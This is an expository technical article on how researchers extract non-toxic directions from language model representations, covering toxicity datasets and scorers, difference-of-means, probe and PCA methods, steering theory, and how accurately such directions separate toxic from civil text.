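# Non-toxic directions in language model representations: how they are extracted and how well they separate toxic from safe text

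## Toxic text, representations and directions

A non-toxic direction is a vector that points from a language model's representations of toxic text towards its representations of non-toxic text. These representations are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Researchers find the direction by comparing the representations of insults and slurs with those of civil text. They use it to detect toxicity, by scoring a text on its position along the direction, and to steer the model, by shifting its representations along the direction while it generates text.

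Interest in both uses comes from the fact that models trained on web text can produce toxic text even from harmless-looking openings. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) showed this in five models of the time, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. A direction offers a remedy that doesn't require retraining the model, but it is hard to know what the direction has captured. Two sets of examples that differ in toxicity usually differ in other ways too, such as swear words, topic and length, and a vector that separates the sets may track any of these. Even a vector that does track toxicity may have little effect on what the model writes.

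### What counts as toxic

Much of the field takes its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017 to score online comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as any "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably make someone leave the conversation. Jigsaw deliberately chose the word over "abuse" and "hate speech". In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain that hate speech is narrower in that it targets people for protected characteristics, whereas toxicity covers rude language in general. Hate speech can also be polite on the surface, which makes it hard for a toxicity detector to catch.

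Toxic text is also different from harmful information. Polite instructions for building a bomb are harmful, but they contain nothing rude that a toxicity detector is designed to flag. Refusal, when a chat model declines a request, is also distinct from toxicity. A model can refuse a polite question about poisons, and it can produce slurs that nobody asked for. So a direction that separates refused requests from answered ones is not necessarily a non-toxic direction, though the two could overlap in a particular model.

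Some toxic texts offend by their wording and others by what they claim. Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) encountered this difference while building *ParaDetox*, a collection of toxic sentences with civil paraphrases. Crowd workers could easily change "this moron" to "this person", but they could not detoxify a sentence calling Wikipedia a bunch of racists without changing its meaning. The researchers chose to leave such cases out. A direction extracted from pairs like these will probably reflect toxic wording more than toxic claims.

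Toxicity labels come from people or software. For *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, several annotators judged whether each of more than 100,000 Wikipedia discussion comments was toxic or healthy. Such judgments depend on who makes them. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. Labels also depend on the instructions annotators receive. Perspective publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people away, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, its annotators could apply the label if a comment met either condition.

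Human labelling is too slow for the volume of text that models generate, so most studies grade output with a toxicity scorer, a separate classifier that returns a number between 0 and 1. Perspective has been the usual choice. Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgement and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents, with a correlation of 0.83. On 100 texts written by GPT-2, agreement fell to 80% and the correlation to 0.65. This drop matters because steering experiments grade machine-written text.

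Researchers disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability of toxicity, since Jigsaw calibrates the scores. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a sample that was half toxic, which no real corpus resembles. Their objection looks right, because a score of 0.7 cannot mean a 70% chance of toxicity where toxic comments are rare. They also collect evidence of systematic errors. The sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests, while hate speech without slurs tends to go undetected.

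Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which a newer version of Perspective changed the labels of about 10,000 RealToxicityPrompts openings from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 from non-toxic to toxic, cutting the number labelled toxic by 49%. Scores from different years are therefore hard to compare. The service is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as its last day and offers no help with migration. After that, nobody will be able to recompute the scores. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets.

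Some researchers had already moved away from Perspective. *Whispering Experts* (2024), a study of detoxification through individual neurons, used a separate classifier because Perspective can change without notice. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data from three public Jigsaw competitions. It therefore reflects Jigsaw's notion of toxicity, and its agreement with Perspective only weakly confirms a result. Evaluation can also be circular. If Perspective is used both to label the examples from which a direction is extracted and to grade the steered output, success may show only that the direction tracks Perspective's scores.

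### The datasets

Five collections recur in the experiments.

- Jigsaw's toxic comment dataset consists of English Wikipedia comments that human raters marked as toxic or not, and also for five narrower categories such as threat and insult. Hugging Face's *JigsawToxicityPred* copy has 159,571 comments for training and 63,978 for testing.
- Civil Comments holds about two million reader comments from some 50 news sites, written between 2015 and 2017, as Hugging Face's *Civil Comments* page records. Each comment's toxicity score is the fraction of annotators who found it toxic.
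- RealToxicityPrompts contains about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages. Its labels are Perspective scores, with 0.5 as the cut-off for toxic.
- ToxiGen, by Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), comprises 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, which GPT-3 wrote. Half are toxic and half benign, and 98.2% contain no slur or swear word.
- ParaDetox pairs 12,610 toxic sentences with 20,437 civil paraphrases by crowd workers, who made only 1.36 changes per sentence on average.

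Many steering studies use a small "challenge" subset of RealToxicityPrompts. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, describe it as 1,199 prompts that elicit extremely toxic output, and *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) still used it. Gehman and colleagues originally counted 1,225 prompts that drew at least one highly toxic continuation from each of their five models. Because these prompts are worst cases, toxicity figures on them are far higher than in ordinary use.

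### From text to vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. In GPT-2 medium, the model that Lee and colleagues study, each vector has 1,024 numbers and passes through 24 layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector at any point is the sum of the starting vector and all updates so far. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and its value for a given token at a given layer is a representation, or activation. A text has one representation per token per layer, so researchers must choose which to use in each study.

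Each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, which is how the representation of "stupid" can come to differ between "a stupid mistake" and "you stupid". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token's vector separately. Its output is a weighted sum:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Here x is the incoming vector and n is the number of neurons, 4,096 per layer in GPT-2 medium. Each vᵢ is a value vector, fixed once training ends. The weight mᵢ is the neuron's activation. To compute it, the model takes the dot product of x with the neuron's key vector, which is also fixed, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.) A neuron therefore always changes the residual stream along the same line, by an amount that depends on the text.

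After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. The higher the result, the more likely that token is to come next. Researchers can therefore interpret a value vector by checking which tokens have the largest dot products with it. Steering can work because a shift in the residual stream changes these products and therefore the model's choice of words.

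### Directions, projections and cosines

As a two-dimensional example, suppose a toxic comment has the representation (1, 2), and the same comment without its insult has (4, 6). Subtracting the toxic vector from the non-toxic one gives a non-toxic direction, (3, 4). The toxic direction is its reverse, (−3, −4).

Dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The projection of any representation onto this direction is their dot product. The toxic comment, at (1, 2), scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 and the cleaned one scores 7.2, so a higher projection means less toxic. A detector might put its cut-off halfway, at 4.7. A new comment at (5, 5) scores 7.0 and passes. Another at (6, −1) scores 2.8 and is flagged, even though it is far from the original toxic comment. Projection ignores differences at right angles to the direction, which causes errors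 unless toxicity varies only along that line. Steering the toxic comment means adding a multiple of the direction to its representation. Adding the direction twice moves the comment to (2.2, 3.6) and raises its projection to 4.2.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. It is 0 for vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (4, −3), and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. Two random vectors of 1,024 numbers typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.3 is far above chance, even though it looks small.

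The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode concepts people can recognise as linear directions among their representations. If a single direction encodes toxicity in general, then a direction computed from one sample of text should separate toxic from non-toxic text in other samples, and moving a representation along it should change how toxic the model's writing is. Either prediction could fail while the other holds. A single direction may not be enough, because insults, threats and veiled stereotypes might each have their own, or because toxicity might depend on combinations that no linear direction captures, such as who uses a slur and about whom.

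If a direction perfectly separates the examples used to compute it, that is no evidence for the hypothesis. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 1,025 texts by label, even if the labels are random. Testing the direction requires texts that were not used to compute it.

Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021) introduced the idea of toxic directions to the detoxification literature in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*. They adapted earlier work on gender bias, which had compared sentences such as "he was a doctor" and "she was a doctor". Offensive words have no such counterpart, so they masked these words and compared each sentence with its masked version in BERT, a model that encodes text. They used the differences to derive a toxic subspace, which is spanned by several toxic directions. After they removed it, a classifier found almost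 no toxic representations left. They deliberately did not test text generation, so the result concerned only detection. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Autoregressive Reward Guided Representation Editing* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase "non-toxic semantic directions". It starts from the linear representation hypothesis and uses such a direction to steer eight language models.

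### How researchers measure success

Accuracy, the simplest measure of detection, is the share of texts a detector classifies correctly. It depends on the cut-off for calling a text toxic and on the mix of toxic and non-toxic examples. About 78% of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are non-toxic, so a detector that labelled every prompt non-toxic would be about 78% accurate without detecting any toxic ones.

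AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids both problems. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, describe it as the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which here means scoring a toxic text as more toxic than a safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.0. AUROC can miss some biases, a limitation that Borkan and colleagues set out to show. If a detector scores every comment that mentions a certain group too high by the same amount, the order within those comments doesn't change and their AUROC can remain perfect, but a threshold chosen on other text will flag harmless ones as toxic. The same can happen when a direction is applied to a new kind of text.

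To evaluate steering, researchers have the model continue a set of prompts and score the continuations for toxicity. The results depend heavily on how the scores are summarized. Gehman and colleagues generated 25 continuations per prompt and found that GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of non-toxic prompts. Surana, Rathod and Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, generated one continuation per prompt with the same small GPT-2, and about 4.2% of those from non-toxic prompts were toxic. Changes in the Perspective scorer and a different selection of prompts may explain part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from counting the worst of 25 continuations instead of a single one. Other studies report the average score over all continuations.

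A model that has stopped making sense can easily score low on toxicity, so steering studies also report perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, unmodified GPT-2 medium has a perplexity of 21.7 on Wikipedia text, which means it is about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 22 equally likely ones. A higher perplexity after steering indicates that the model has become less fluent. However, a steered model can predict Wikipedia text well and still give strange answers to a heated prompt.

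## Computing a direction from labelled text

To compute a non-toxic direction, researchers run toxic and non-toxic texts through a model, record one vector for each text, and reduce the difference between the two groups to a single vector. They can do this by comparing the groups' averages, training a classifier, or finding the axis along which toxic and non-toxic texts differ most. These methods can give very different directions on the same data, and the direction that best separates the texts is not always the best one for steering the model.

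### One vector per text

The labelled texts can be two unpaired sets, such as the toxic and harmless comments in Jigsaw's dataset, or pairs of texts. Either way, researchers must choose a layer and decide whether to use one token's representation or average over several tokens.

Lee and colleagues average GPT-2 medium's last-layer vectors over all the tokens in a comment. Xiao and colleagues also use the final layer but keep only the last token, reasoning that attention has by then gathered information from the whole text. Averaging gives little weight to the few tokens of an insult in a long comment. The model also uses the last token's vector to predict the next word, so that vector partly reflects where the text breaks off.

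In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) average activations over the tokens of the model's response, excluding the prompt. They study honesty and compassion, but their method would also work for toxicity. Since steering acts on one token at a time, they checked whether a direction computed from averages still separated individual tokens, and it did. In *DESTEIN*, a detoxification study, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) record the output of every attention head in every layer instead of the residual stream, and compute a separate direction for each head.

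Researchers usually choose the layer by trial. Herbster and colleagues tried steering at each of the 80 layers of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and got the best results at about layer 26 for honesty and 29 for compassion. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, chose layer 13 of a much smaller Llama model after similar tests. The layer where steering works best is not necessarily the one where the two classes are easiest to tell apart.

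### The formulas

Write a₁, …, aₙ for the representations of the non-toxic texts and b₁, …, bₙ for those of the toxic ones. The difference of means is

d = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ = (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n and μ₋ = (b₁ + … + bₙ)/n

With paired texts, this equals the average of the differences aᵢ − bᵢ, which is how Li and colleagues write it. Pairing only changes which texts are used, and therefore what besides toxicity might differ between the two averages.

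A logistic probe, the most common kind of linear probe, gives each representation x a probability of being non-toxic:

P(non-toxic | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + c))

Training adjusts the weight vector w and the constant c to give the labelled examples' correct labels high probabilities. The vector w then serves as the non-toxic direction. Lee and colleagues train their probe to predict "toxic", so its weight vector is a toxic direction.

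*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the difference of means depends only on the two averages, while the probe's weights depend on every example and can separate the classes better. The probe's direction also depends on how long it is trained, so two researchers with the same texts could get different directions. If w starts at zero and the classes are equally large, the first training step moves it exactly along the difference of means. Im and Li show that later steps can move w well away from that direction, especially when there are few examples.

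Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from the paired differences dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ. The first principal component is the unit vector u that makes this sum as large as possible:

(u·(d₁ − d))² + … + (u·(dₙ − d))²

Here d is the average of the differences, which equals the difference of means. Standard PCA centres the data by subtracting d from every difference before looking for an axis. This is odd here, because it discards the average gap between toxic and non-toxic texts and keeps only the variation around it. An uncentred version skips the subtraction and finds the axis u that maximises the sum of (u·dᵢ)².

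Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds several axes at once. Researchers stack the differences as the rows of a matrix D and factor it:

D = USVᵀ

The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are orthogonal unit vectors, ordered by how much of D each accounts for. The first column, v₁, is the first principal component of the differences if the rows of D are centred (dᵢ − d), and the uncentred version if they are not. The first k columns span a toxic subspace, and P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vₖvₖᵀ projects any representation onto it. SVD also works on vectors that aren't differences, and Lee and colleagues apply it to 128 value vectors that resemble their probe.

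The next step is to set the vector's length. *Selective Steering* (2026) divides the difference of means, d, by its own length to get a unit vector, d/|d|. Herbster and colleagues also scale their probe's weight vector to unit length, but then multiply it by the gap between the two classes' average projections, so that adding it once moves a text's representation along the direction by that gap.

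The second is to fix the sign. The difference of means and a probe both have a definite sign, but a principal component doesn't, because u and −u fit the data equally well. *EasySteer* (2025), which describes a software framework for steering, gives a rule that replaces u by −u if the average projection u·μ₊ is smaller than u·μ₋. This rule is reliable when the two averages are far apart along u. If u is nearly orthogonal to the difference of means, the averages are close together and a few different examples could change the sign.

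### Candidate directions without labels

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that looks for directions without being told which texts are toxic. Singh (2025), in *Theoretical and Empirical Advances in Steering Neural Language Models*, writes it as

ŷ = Wₒ ReLU(Wᵢx + bᵢ) + bₒ

The network expands a representation x into a longer list of numbers, sets the negative ones to zero (ReLU), and uses the rest to compute ŷ, an approximation of x. Training penalises the difference between ŷ and x. It also forces most of the numbers in the list to be zero for any given text, either by penalising their total size or by keeping only the largest few. Each number multiplies one column of Wₒ, so ŷ is a weighted sum of a few of Wₒ's many columns.

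Each column is a candidate direction. Sparsity is meant to keep unrelated concepts in separate columns, so that one might represent insults and another legal language. Labels are then used to identify which columns respond to toxic text.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's representations had only two numbers. Toxic texts average (0, 0) and non-toxic texts average (2, 1). Within each class, the texts scatter around their average in the same bell-shaped cloud, with covariance matrix

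Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

Each number has a variance of 1, and the two tend to rise and fall together. A property unrelated to toxicity, such as formality, might cause them to move together.

For any direction w, a detector can project texts onto w and put its cut-off halfway between the projected averages. If the classes are equally common, its accuracy is

Φ( w·d / (2√(wᵀΣw)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is the gap between the classes along w, and the square root is the spread of each class along w. A good detector needs a large gap relative to the spread.

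| Method | Direction | Accuracy | Cosine with difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (2, 1) | 80.9% | 1.00 |
| Best linear classifier | (2, −1) | 86.8% | 0.60 |
| First principal component, centred | (1, 1) | 78.5% | 0.95 |
| First principal component, uncentred | (3, 2) | 80.0% | 0.99 |

The best linear classifier for clouds like these has the weights Σ⁻¹d = (3.33, −1.67), which point along (2, −1). A logistic probe approaches this direction as training data grow. The weight on the second number is negative, even though non-toxic texts have higher second numbers on average, because the second number is a good guide to formality, which moves both numbers together. Subtracting some of the second number from the first removes the effect of formality and leaves a clearer signal.

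The direction (2, −1) is a poor one to push a representation in, for the same reason that it is a good detector. Adding it to a representation at the toxic mean, (0, 0), moves the first number towards the non-toxic mean but lowers the second to −1, further from the non-toxic average of 1. Allowing for the shape of the cloud, about 8% of non-toxic texts lie at least as far from their mean as (0, 0) does, but only 0.4% lie as far out as (2, −1), so the push makes the representation look less like ordinary non-toxic text.

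A smaller push doesn't solve the problem. With Herbster and colleagues' scaling, the classifier's vector would be (1.2, −0.6). Adding it to the toxic mean gives exactly the score of the average non-toxic text, but still moves the second number the wrong way. Adding the difference of means, (2, 1), moves the toxic mean onto the non-toxic mean. For the same reason, *Selective Steering* is wrong to describe the difference of means as the direction that maximally separates the classes. That is true only in special cases, such as when the clouds are round.

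For the principal components, suppose each toxic text is paired with a non-toxic text drawn at random. The differences then have mean d = (2, 1) and covariance 2Σ. Centring removes the mean, so PCA uses only 2Σ, whose longest axis is (1, 1), regardless of the gap between the classes. If the non-toxic mean were at (1, −1) instead, centred PCA would still give (1, 1), and a detector using it would do no better than guessing. It reaches 78.5% here only because (1, 1) happens to lie close to the difference of means. Without centring, PCA uses 2Σ + ddᵀ, or [[6, 3.6], [3.6, 3]], whose longest axis is (3, 2), also close to the difference of means.

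Well-matched pairs help uncentred PCA. If the two texts in each pair were equally formal, their shared formality would cancel in the difference and the axis would become (2, 1). Such pairs can make centred PCA fail, however. Im and Li point out that if every pair differs by the same vector, centring leaves nothing, so the first principal component is undefined. Centred PCA can still succeed if pairs differ mainly in how much toxicity separates them, because the differences then vary along the toxic direction. But when Im and Li measured real representations of examples of corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction), the principal component of the differences was nearly at right angles to the axis that separated the classes.

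It is less clear how much these differences matter in a real model. Herbster and colleagues found that their probe directions closely aligned with the difference of means at every layer, for both honesty and compassion. One likely reason is that their honesty probe was trained on only 50 scenarios, far too few to estimate the correlations among thousands of dimensions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mean-difference and PCA vectors had nearly equal effects on behaviour even where their cosine was −0.54, but this could also happen if neither vector had much effect. Im and Li compared methods on seven behaviours, not including toxicity, and found that the difference of means steered multiple-choice answers more accurately than PCA or a classifier on all seven.

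### What each published method centres

Since centring can delete the class gap, it matters which average a method subtracts, and papers use the word for different operations.

Wang and colleagues, in their work on BERT, enter every difference twice, once as toxic minus non-toxic and once reversed. The combined set averages zero, so centring the data for PCA does not remove the average difference between toxic and non-toxic text. They decided against using the differences in one direction only because centring would have changed the toxic directions, they would have had to restore the average for every new sentence, and an average from the training data might not suit new text.

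The "Center PCA" option in *EasySteer* has the same effect. It subtracts each pair's midpoint from both texts' representations, which leaves half the difference and its negative, and so keeps the gap between the classes. The "Diff PCA" option applies PCA to the plain differences. A standard PCA routine would first subtract their average, which may remove that gap.

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, introduce ProFS, a method that removes a toxic subspace from a model's MLP weights. They also speak of centring, but they don't subtract the average difference. They take the mean non-toxic representation μ and remove each difference's component along it:

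tᵢ = dᵢ − (dᵢ·μ / |μ|²) μ

Uppaal and colleagues remove the component along μ because μ mostly encodes commas, brackets and other frequent tokens, which the model needs. When they skipped this step, the edited GPT-2 produced nonsense and its perplexity rose from 32.5 to 94.9. The step removes only the part of the difference between the toxic and non-toxic mean vectors that lies along μ. If the two vectors differed only in length, it would remove the whole difference, and they are almost parallel in GPT-2 medium. However, the swear words found in the leading vectors suggest that enough of the difference remains.

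Swapping the labels within a pair doesn't change the axes ProFS finds, as long as μ stays the same. This is because SVD depends on the sum of the products tᵢtᵢᵀ, and reversing a difference tᵢ leaves its product unchanged. Uppaal and colleagues confirm that ProFS works almost as well with half the pairs mislabelled, whereas a difference of means would shrink to almost nothing. As they point out, this makes ProFS robust to noisy labels. But it also means that the method finds whatever differs most within pairs, whether or not it relates to toxicity, so somebody has to inspect the result.

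The researchers listed the tokens closest to each singular vector in GPT-2. For the first two vectors, these were swear words and insults. For the third, they were words like "disclaimer" and "opinion", and for the fourth, words like "nation" and "globalization". The researchers kept two vectors for GPT-2 and ten for each of the larger models, after estimating the rank statistically and cross-validating.

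Xiao and colleagues compute their non-toxic direction by applying PCA to non-toxic-minus-toxic differences, but they don't specify whether they centre the differences first or how they choose the direction's sign. The sign matters for their steering step, which adds a positive multiple of the direction, but not for their interpolation between toxic and non-toxic representations, which uses a formula that gives the same answer for u and −u.

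| Method | What it removes before finding the axis | Does the class gap survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing, since differences of both signs average zero | Yes |
| *EasySteer*, "Center PCA" | Each pair's midpoint | Yes |
| *EasySteer*, "Diff PCA" | The average difference, if the PCA routine centres | Not if it centres |
| Uppaal and colleagues | The component along the mean non-toxic representation | Yes, apart from that component |
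| Xiao and colleagues | Unspecified | Depends on the PCA routine |

### Why add the difference of means?

The worked example suggests that the difference of means is a good vector to add, and several theorems make this claim precise for the general case.

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, look for the smallest change that makes toxic representations match non-toxic ones on average. They consider affine functions, which multiply a representation by a matrix and add a vector: s(h) = Wh + b. The function applies only to toxic representations and leaves the others alone. Among all such functions that give both classes the same mean, they ask which has the smallest expected squared change, E|s(h) − h|². The answer is to leave W as the identity matrix and add the difference of means:

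s(h) = h + μ₊ − μ₋

Any function that shifts the toxic mean to the non-toxic mean must move toxic representations by d on average. The expected squared change equals |d|² plus the variance of the moves. Moving every representation by d makes the variance zero, so no other such function has a smaller expected squared change.

The theorem requires only that the data have finite means and variances, but "optimal" here means only that the shift changes the representations as little as possible. The theorem doesn't predict what the model will write, which depends on how later layers process the representations. It also assumes that the toxic representations are already known. If the shift is applied to every representation, the non-toxic ones move too and the gap between the classes stays the same. In experiments on gender bias, Singh trained a small neural network to decide which representations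 to move.

When the toxic and non-toxic means are equal, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, but a non-linear one still might. Suppose insults lie on one side of the non-toxic mean and threats lie equally far on the other, so that the toxic and non-toxic means coincide. The theorem then requires no change, even though a non-linear classifier could easily detect both kinds of toxic text.

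Singh and colleagues go one step further by requiring the covariances to match as well. The best affine function then has

W = Σ₋^(−1/2) (Σ₋^(1/2) Σ₊ Σ₋^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₋^(−1/2) and b = μ₊ − Wμ₋

where Σ₋ and Σ₊ are the covariance matrices of toxic and non-toxic representations. This stretches and rotates the toxic cloud into the shape of the non-toxic one as well as moving it. In the worked example the two clouds already have the same shape, so W is the identity and the formula reduces to adding (2, 1). The method needs covariance matrices that can be inverted. With few examples they can't be, and Singh's remedy is to add a small constant to their diagonals.

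Im and Li derive the same vector from paired texts. They look for the single vector v that, when added to each toxic representation bᵢ, brings it closest on average to its non-toxic partner aᵢ. The difference of means minimises the mean of |aᵢ − bᵢ − v|², just as the ordinary average minimises squared error for a list of numbers. Because v is optimal only on average, adding it can still leave outliers far from their partners.

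Both arguments measure distances between representations, whereas a post by the research group EleutherAI considers how the model uses them. Suppose the model measures toxicity with a linear score β·h, where β is unknown. If this score, with suitable scaling, predicts the labels better than a constant guess, then β·d must be positive, so adding d always raises the model's non-toxic score. No other direction has this guarantee, because for each one there is a possible β for which adding it lowers the score.

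In the worked example, the model might measure toxicity by the second number alone, so that β = (0, 1). This is plausible because that score sorts 69% of texts correctly. Adding the difference of means, (2, 1), raises the score by 1, but adding the best classifier's direction, (2, −1), lowers it by 1 and makes the text more toxic by the model's measure. If the model instead uses β = (2, −1), then pushing along (2, −1) has the largest effect for its length. The difference of means is therefore the safe choice when nobody knows how the model uses its representations, though pushing along β is better when β is known.

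Removing a direction is a different operation from adding one. The usual recipe for removal subtracts a representation's component along the unit direction, h − (h·u)u. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, prove that with the difference of means this is the smallest affine change that removes the linear signal, provided the representations have zero mean and the identity matrix as their covariance. Real representations generally meet neither condition. For the general case they cite LEACE, a formula by Belrose and colleagues. Applied to the worked example, with m = (1, 0.5) as the overall mean, LEACE gives

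h − [(2, −1)·(h − m) / 3] (2, 1)

The formula uses each vector for the step it suits, measuring each text with the best classifier, (2, −1), and then moving it along the difference of means, (2, 1).

This operation moves both class averages to their midpoint, (1, 0.5). Wang and colleagues object to using it for toxicity because the goal is not a half-toxic sentence. Singh and colleagues add that a model with no trace of the concept might no longer be able to tell toxic text from non-toxic text, and could even write more toxic text.

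### How researchers make paired texts

Paired texts are meant to differ in toxicity and little else, but each way of making them adds some differences of its own.

Wang and colleagues make non-toxic versions of toxic sentences by masking words. Their procedure hides each word in turn, scores the result with a toxicity classifier, and masks the word whose removal lowers the score most. It repeats this until the probability of toxicity falls below 0.25, and discards any step that changes the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by cosine similarity. In "you're a complete idiot if that's what you think", it masks only "idiot". Each toxic sentence and its masked version therefore have almost the same topic and structure. But every non-toxic text contains a mask, which toxic texts don't need, so part of the direction may encode the presence of a mask. The classifier's errors can also affect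 the direction. If it treated the name of a minority group as toxic, the procedure would mask the name, and the direction would encode it. Wang and colleagues used a classifier trained on rebalanced data to reduce this risk.

Li and colleagues made their pairs by paraphrasing. They had GPT-2 large generate 10,000 texts without a prompt, selected the 500 that Perspective scored as most toxic, and asked GPT-4 to rewrite each in a "non-toxic, respectful, and positive manner". The rewrites are complete sentences, which avoids the blanks, but GPT-4 was told to make them respectful and positive as well as non-toxic, so the direction may run from toxic to cheerful rather than from toxic to neutral. It may also run from GPT-2's style to GPT-4's. Li and colleagues tried to limit some of these differences by keeping only pairs whose two texts had similar likelihoods under the model, since a large gap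 might reflect fluency. They also put a cue for toxicity before each toxic text and one for non-toxicity before each rewrite. They found that this produced more effective vectors, but it means the direction partly reflects the cues.

Lee and colleagues generate both halves of each pair with GPT-2 medium. They prompt the model with a Wikipedia sentence and use its normal continuation as the non-toxic text. For the toxic text, they use PPLM, a technique that shifts the model's activations during generation to raise a classifier's score, with their own toxicity probe as the classifier. This produces 24,576 pairs, which Uppaal and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues later used to extract directions.

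The two texts in such a pair share only an opening, so they can differ in topic, length and fluency. Some texts labelled toxic also aren't toxic. In one example from Uppaal and colleagues, the non-toxic text describes how netball associations handle a scandal, and the text labelled toxic reports, without rudeness, that the associations have cancelled a tournament. Random labelling errors like this do limited harm because averaging over many pairs dilutes them.

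The circularity is a more serious problem. PPLM moves the model's activations in whatever direction raises the probe's score, so the resulting texts are toxic by that probe's measure. If a direction extracted from them resembles the probe, the resemblance is therefore not independent evidence that the model has a single toxic direction. Any non-toxic feature that raises the probe's score can also end up in the pairs, and then in the new direction.

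Jigsaw's labels also affect the evaluation. The probe was trained on them, and both Uppaal and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues score their models' output with Detoxify, which was also trained on Jigsaw's labels. An independent test would need texts and labels from another source.

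## How well directions separate text of the same kind

In most published tests of toxicity directions, researchers split a single dataset at random, train a probe on most of it and measure accuracy on the rest. Lee and colleagues tested their probe this way on Jigsaw comments and found it 94% accurate. That is only about four percentage points better than a detector that never flags anything, which is right about 90% of the time on Jigsaw's data. Research on a related concept, harmfulness, also suggests that a direction can score highly by tracking vocabulary, even in an untrained model.

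### Accuracy on Jigsaw's comments

Several later studies repeated the test. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, ran it on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Cho, Kim and Ko (2025), in *DAPI*, used GPT-2 Large. *Projecting Out the Malice* uses GPT-2 Medium and Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Like Lee and colleagues, all of them average last-layer representations.

Cho and colleagues count 15,294 toxic comments among the 159,571 in Jigsaw's training file, or 9.6%. Always answering "non-toxic" is therefore right 90.4% of the time. The last column of the table shows what share of that strategy's errors each probe avoids.

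| Model | Study | Accuracy | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Lee and colleagues | 94% | 37% |
| GPT-2 Medium | Yang and colleagues | 95.6% | 54% |
| GPT-2 Medium | *Projecting Out the Malice* | over 94% | over 37% |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | *Projecting Out the Malice* | over 94% | over 37% |
| GPT-2 Large | Cho and colleagues | 91% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Yang and colleagues | 96.1% | 59% |
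| Mistral-7B | Yang and colleagues | 91.0% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yang and colleagues | 92.6% | 23% |

The last column is based on the assumption that 9.6% of the test comments are toxic. That should be about right for GPT-2 Large, but the share may differ for Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, who both report using 561,808 comments, more than twice as many as Jigsaw's labelled training and test comments combined. If half of their comments were toxic, the baseline would be 50%, and an accuracy of 94% would be a strong result.

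Larger and newer models don't do consistently better. GPT-2 Medium, from 2019, beats Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have at least 20 times as many parameters. The choice of layer may partly explain this, since the last layer feeds directly into the prediction of the next word and might retain less about the comment as a whole. Two studies of GPT-2 Medium differ by 1.6 points, so small gaps between models mean little.

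Overall accuracy also doesn't show which errors a probe makes. If 9.6% of comments are toxic, a probe with 94% accuracy could catch all of them and wrongly flag 6.6% of the harmless ones, or it could flag no harmless comments and miss 63% of the toxic ones. Rare kinds of toxicity hardly affect overall accuracy. Jigsaw's training file contains only 478 threats, so missing every one would lower a probe's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

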